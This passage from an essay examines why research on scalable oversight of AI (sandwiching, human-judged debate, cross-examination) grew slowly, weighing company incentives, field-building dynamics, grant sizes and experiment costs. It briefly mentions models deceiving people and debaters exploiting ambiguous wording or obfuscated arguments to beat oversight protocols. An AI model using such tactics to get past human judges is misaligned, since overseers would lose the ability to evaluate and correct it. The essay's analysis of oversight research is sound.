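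One commenter on the post saw this as a reason for safety researchers to stay away. The commenter argued that as models improve, companies will have every reason to look for ways of training them beyond human ability, and a profit-seeking company would be unreasonable not to make this a priority. Safety researchers could leave most of the work to companies and concentrate on exceptions, such as supervising what AI systems learn about human wellbeing. Another commenter defended the research because they thought the main danger came from building larger models, and that making a model of a given size more useful could well reduce the risk of it deceiving people.

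The first commenter was right that companies were interested. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this kind of work as apparently the AI labs' best guess at a plan.

Cotra answered the objection about companies two years before Krueger's post. She expected a company to choose tasks that are easy to supervise, hire the best experts it can find and, if the results disappoint, build a bigger model. Sandwiching instead deliberately gives the supervision to people who know too little. She guessed that projects based on human demonstrations and feedback received hundreds of millions of dollars a year at most, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. She believed that little of the larger sum went towards general methods for supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

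Her answer is persuasive about the kind of research companies would neglect. But the argument from company incentives has a bigger problem in explaining what academics did, because it applies at least as well to adversarial robustness. As Cotra noted, a company can avoid products whose quality is hard to judge, but almost anything it sells has to be reliable. Companies therefore had a strong commercial reason to work on robustness, and academics still produced thousands of papers on it.

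The argument also could have discouraged only people who had heard it, and most machine-learning professors probably had not. But a small number of people motivated by safety did much of the early work on oversight, so losing even a few might have mattered.

In the discussion, Krueger described what he took to be the default view, which included the belief that nobody needs to worry about the amount of human feedback. On that view, developers could in the limit "just pay everyone", and in practice a few thousand examples seemed about enough. He disagreed, and expected the world's entire supply of human labour to fall short of what robust alignment requires. He was reporting an impression and had not surveyed anyone, but it suggests that people close to the subject did not see raters' wages as the main obstacle, which counts against the cost explanation.

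Cotra offered another reason for slow growth that I find more convincing for universities than the one about companies.

A nearly empty research area is hard to join because it has no mentors, nobody to hire and no audience for the results. Up to a point, each newcomer makes the area more attractive to the next. Robustness had long passed that point by 2021, but Cotra's intuition was that practical alignment research had not.

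Academics may also have worried that conferences would be less likely to accept null results or small studies with human participants, but there seems to be little evidence either way. NYU's group put null results in the titles of two papers in 2022 and went on to run a third study. Khan and colleagues' debate experiment, which used human judges, won a best-paper award at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, so a human study with a positive result can do very well there.

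### Grants and what they could buy

In 2021 Open Philanthropy was not seeking applications for the kind of work Cotra described and had not decided how much to prioritise it. But it did support related work that July with a $70,000 grant for the Minecraft contest on learning from human feedback, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MineRL BASALT Competition*.

Open Philanthropy later made three grants of $100,000 to universities to support empirical and theoretical work by professors Jason Lee, Samet Oymak and Dimitris Papailiopoulos. It announced the grants in *Princeton University Scalable Oversight Research*, *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* and *University of Wisconsin–Madison Scalable Oversight Research*.

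OpenAI offered much larger sums. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, it announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million without experience in alignment. Scalable oversight was one of several topics, along with interpretability and adversarial robustness, so only part of the money can have gone to it.

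The table compares a $100,000 grant with the estimated cost of the human work in earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Estimated cost of human work | Repeats that $100,000 would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandwiching test | $2,200–5,600 | 17 to 45 |
| NYU's single-turn debates | $20,000–27,000 | 3 to 5 |
| NYU's live debates (students' wages) | $9,000–41,000 | 2 to 11 |
| Khan and colleagues' human judges | At least $35,000 | At most 2 |
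| OpenAI's Reddit comparisons | $65,000–104,000 | About 1 |

In practice a grant would cover fewer repeats, because it also has to pay for researchers. OpenAI's fellowship for graduate students, for example, provided $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. If the three lead authors of NYU's live debate study spent a combined 18 months on it, their time would have cost $112,500 at the stipend rate. That is almost nine times the $13,000 estimate for the students' wages, which is based on the number of sessions. A shortage of grants could therefore have held the field back even if judges had worked for free.

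The Alignment Project is larger still. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared its initial budget with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It awarded its first grants that month, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant was about £450,000, but grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. They covered all kinds of alignment research.

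AISI invites trials of oversight protocols with people. It suggests testing cross-examination, the rule that OpenAI's debate team added in 2020 to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. NYU's live debates did not use it. AISI also suggests trying prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design meant to avoid obfuscated arguments, which nobody had yet tested in practice. Other suggestions are closer to ordinary psychology, such as testing whether raters do better if they discuss their preferences first, or whether people ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it too readily.

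The cross-examination trial would not have been very expensive. Telling 84% accuracy from 74% would have taken about 512 live sessions. If an ordinary session costs $40, and one with cross-examination costs $60 because it needs an extra debater, the total is about $26,000. Even the fund's smallest grant would cover that. Apparently no one ran the experiment for five years after OpenAI's team proposed the rule, and that is hard to explain by the price of judges alone. A group would also have had to know about the rule, care whether it worked and find a way to imitate it with people.

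### What the money produced

Some of the smaller grants have visible results. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Minecraft contest and NYU's live debates. It also recommended $70,000 for a set of questions that non-experts can't answer even with the internet, a description that closely matches GPQA.

The larger programmes are harder to assess. Open Philanthropy's three university grants covered theory as well as experiments, so they may have paid for few human judgments or none. Most of the Alignment Project's first grants are too recent to have led to finished studies. Academics may also find it hard to plan around the project. The government expected a second round in summer 2026, but AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

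A shortage of grants also doesn't seem to fully explain the slow uptake. If it did, we would expect to find researchers with plans but no money, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that grants outpaced papers.

### Changes that arrived together

Most of the oversight papers in the conference count date from 2023 or later, but it is hard to tell from the timing what caused the increase, because several possible causes changed at around the same time. QuALITY came out at the end of 2021, chat assistants became widely available in late 2022, and GPQA and OpenAI's grants followed in 2023. By mid-2024 researchers had published debate experiments with model judges.

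The problem is easy to see in an equation. Suppose the increase in papers is the sum of separate contributions from better models (m), wider access (a), new datasets (d), grants (g) and cheap judges (j):

increase = m + a + d + g + j

The count is a single number, and many combinations of effects from the five changes could produce it. Yearly figures would help separate those effects only if the changes had happened in clearly different years.

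These explanations may not make separate contributions to the slow uptake. Suppose a project needs a capable model, access to it, a question set and a grant, and that each is available to half of the interested groups, independently of the others. Only one group in 16 then has all four. Giving every group a grant would double the number of projects, as would meeting any other single need, but meeting all four would multiply it by 16. Nobody could say what share of that growth was due to grants, because the effect of a grant depends on what else a group has.

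Timing can still rule out some explanations. OpenAI announced its grants on 14 December 2023, with applications due the following February, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*. The grants can't have caused any growth in 2023, and because research takes time, they probably had little effect on papers from 2024. The Alignment Project made its first awards only a few months before the conference count ended.

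Researchers could learn more by comparing groups that faced the same models and prices but differed in one respect. For example, they could follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant from the Alignment Project, and count the oversight experiments each group ran over the next few years. Both groups would have the same public models and datasets, so a large difference would suggest that funding mattered. But there were only about 60 winners across all of alignment research, and probably too few of them work on oversight for the comparison to detect anything but a very large effect.
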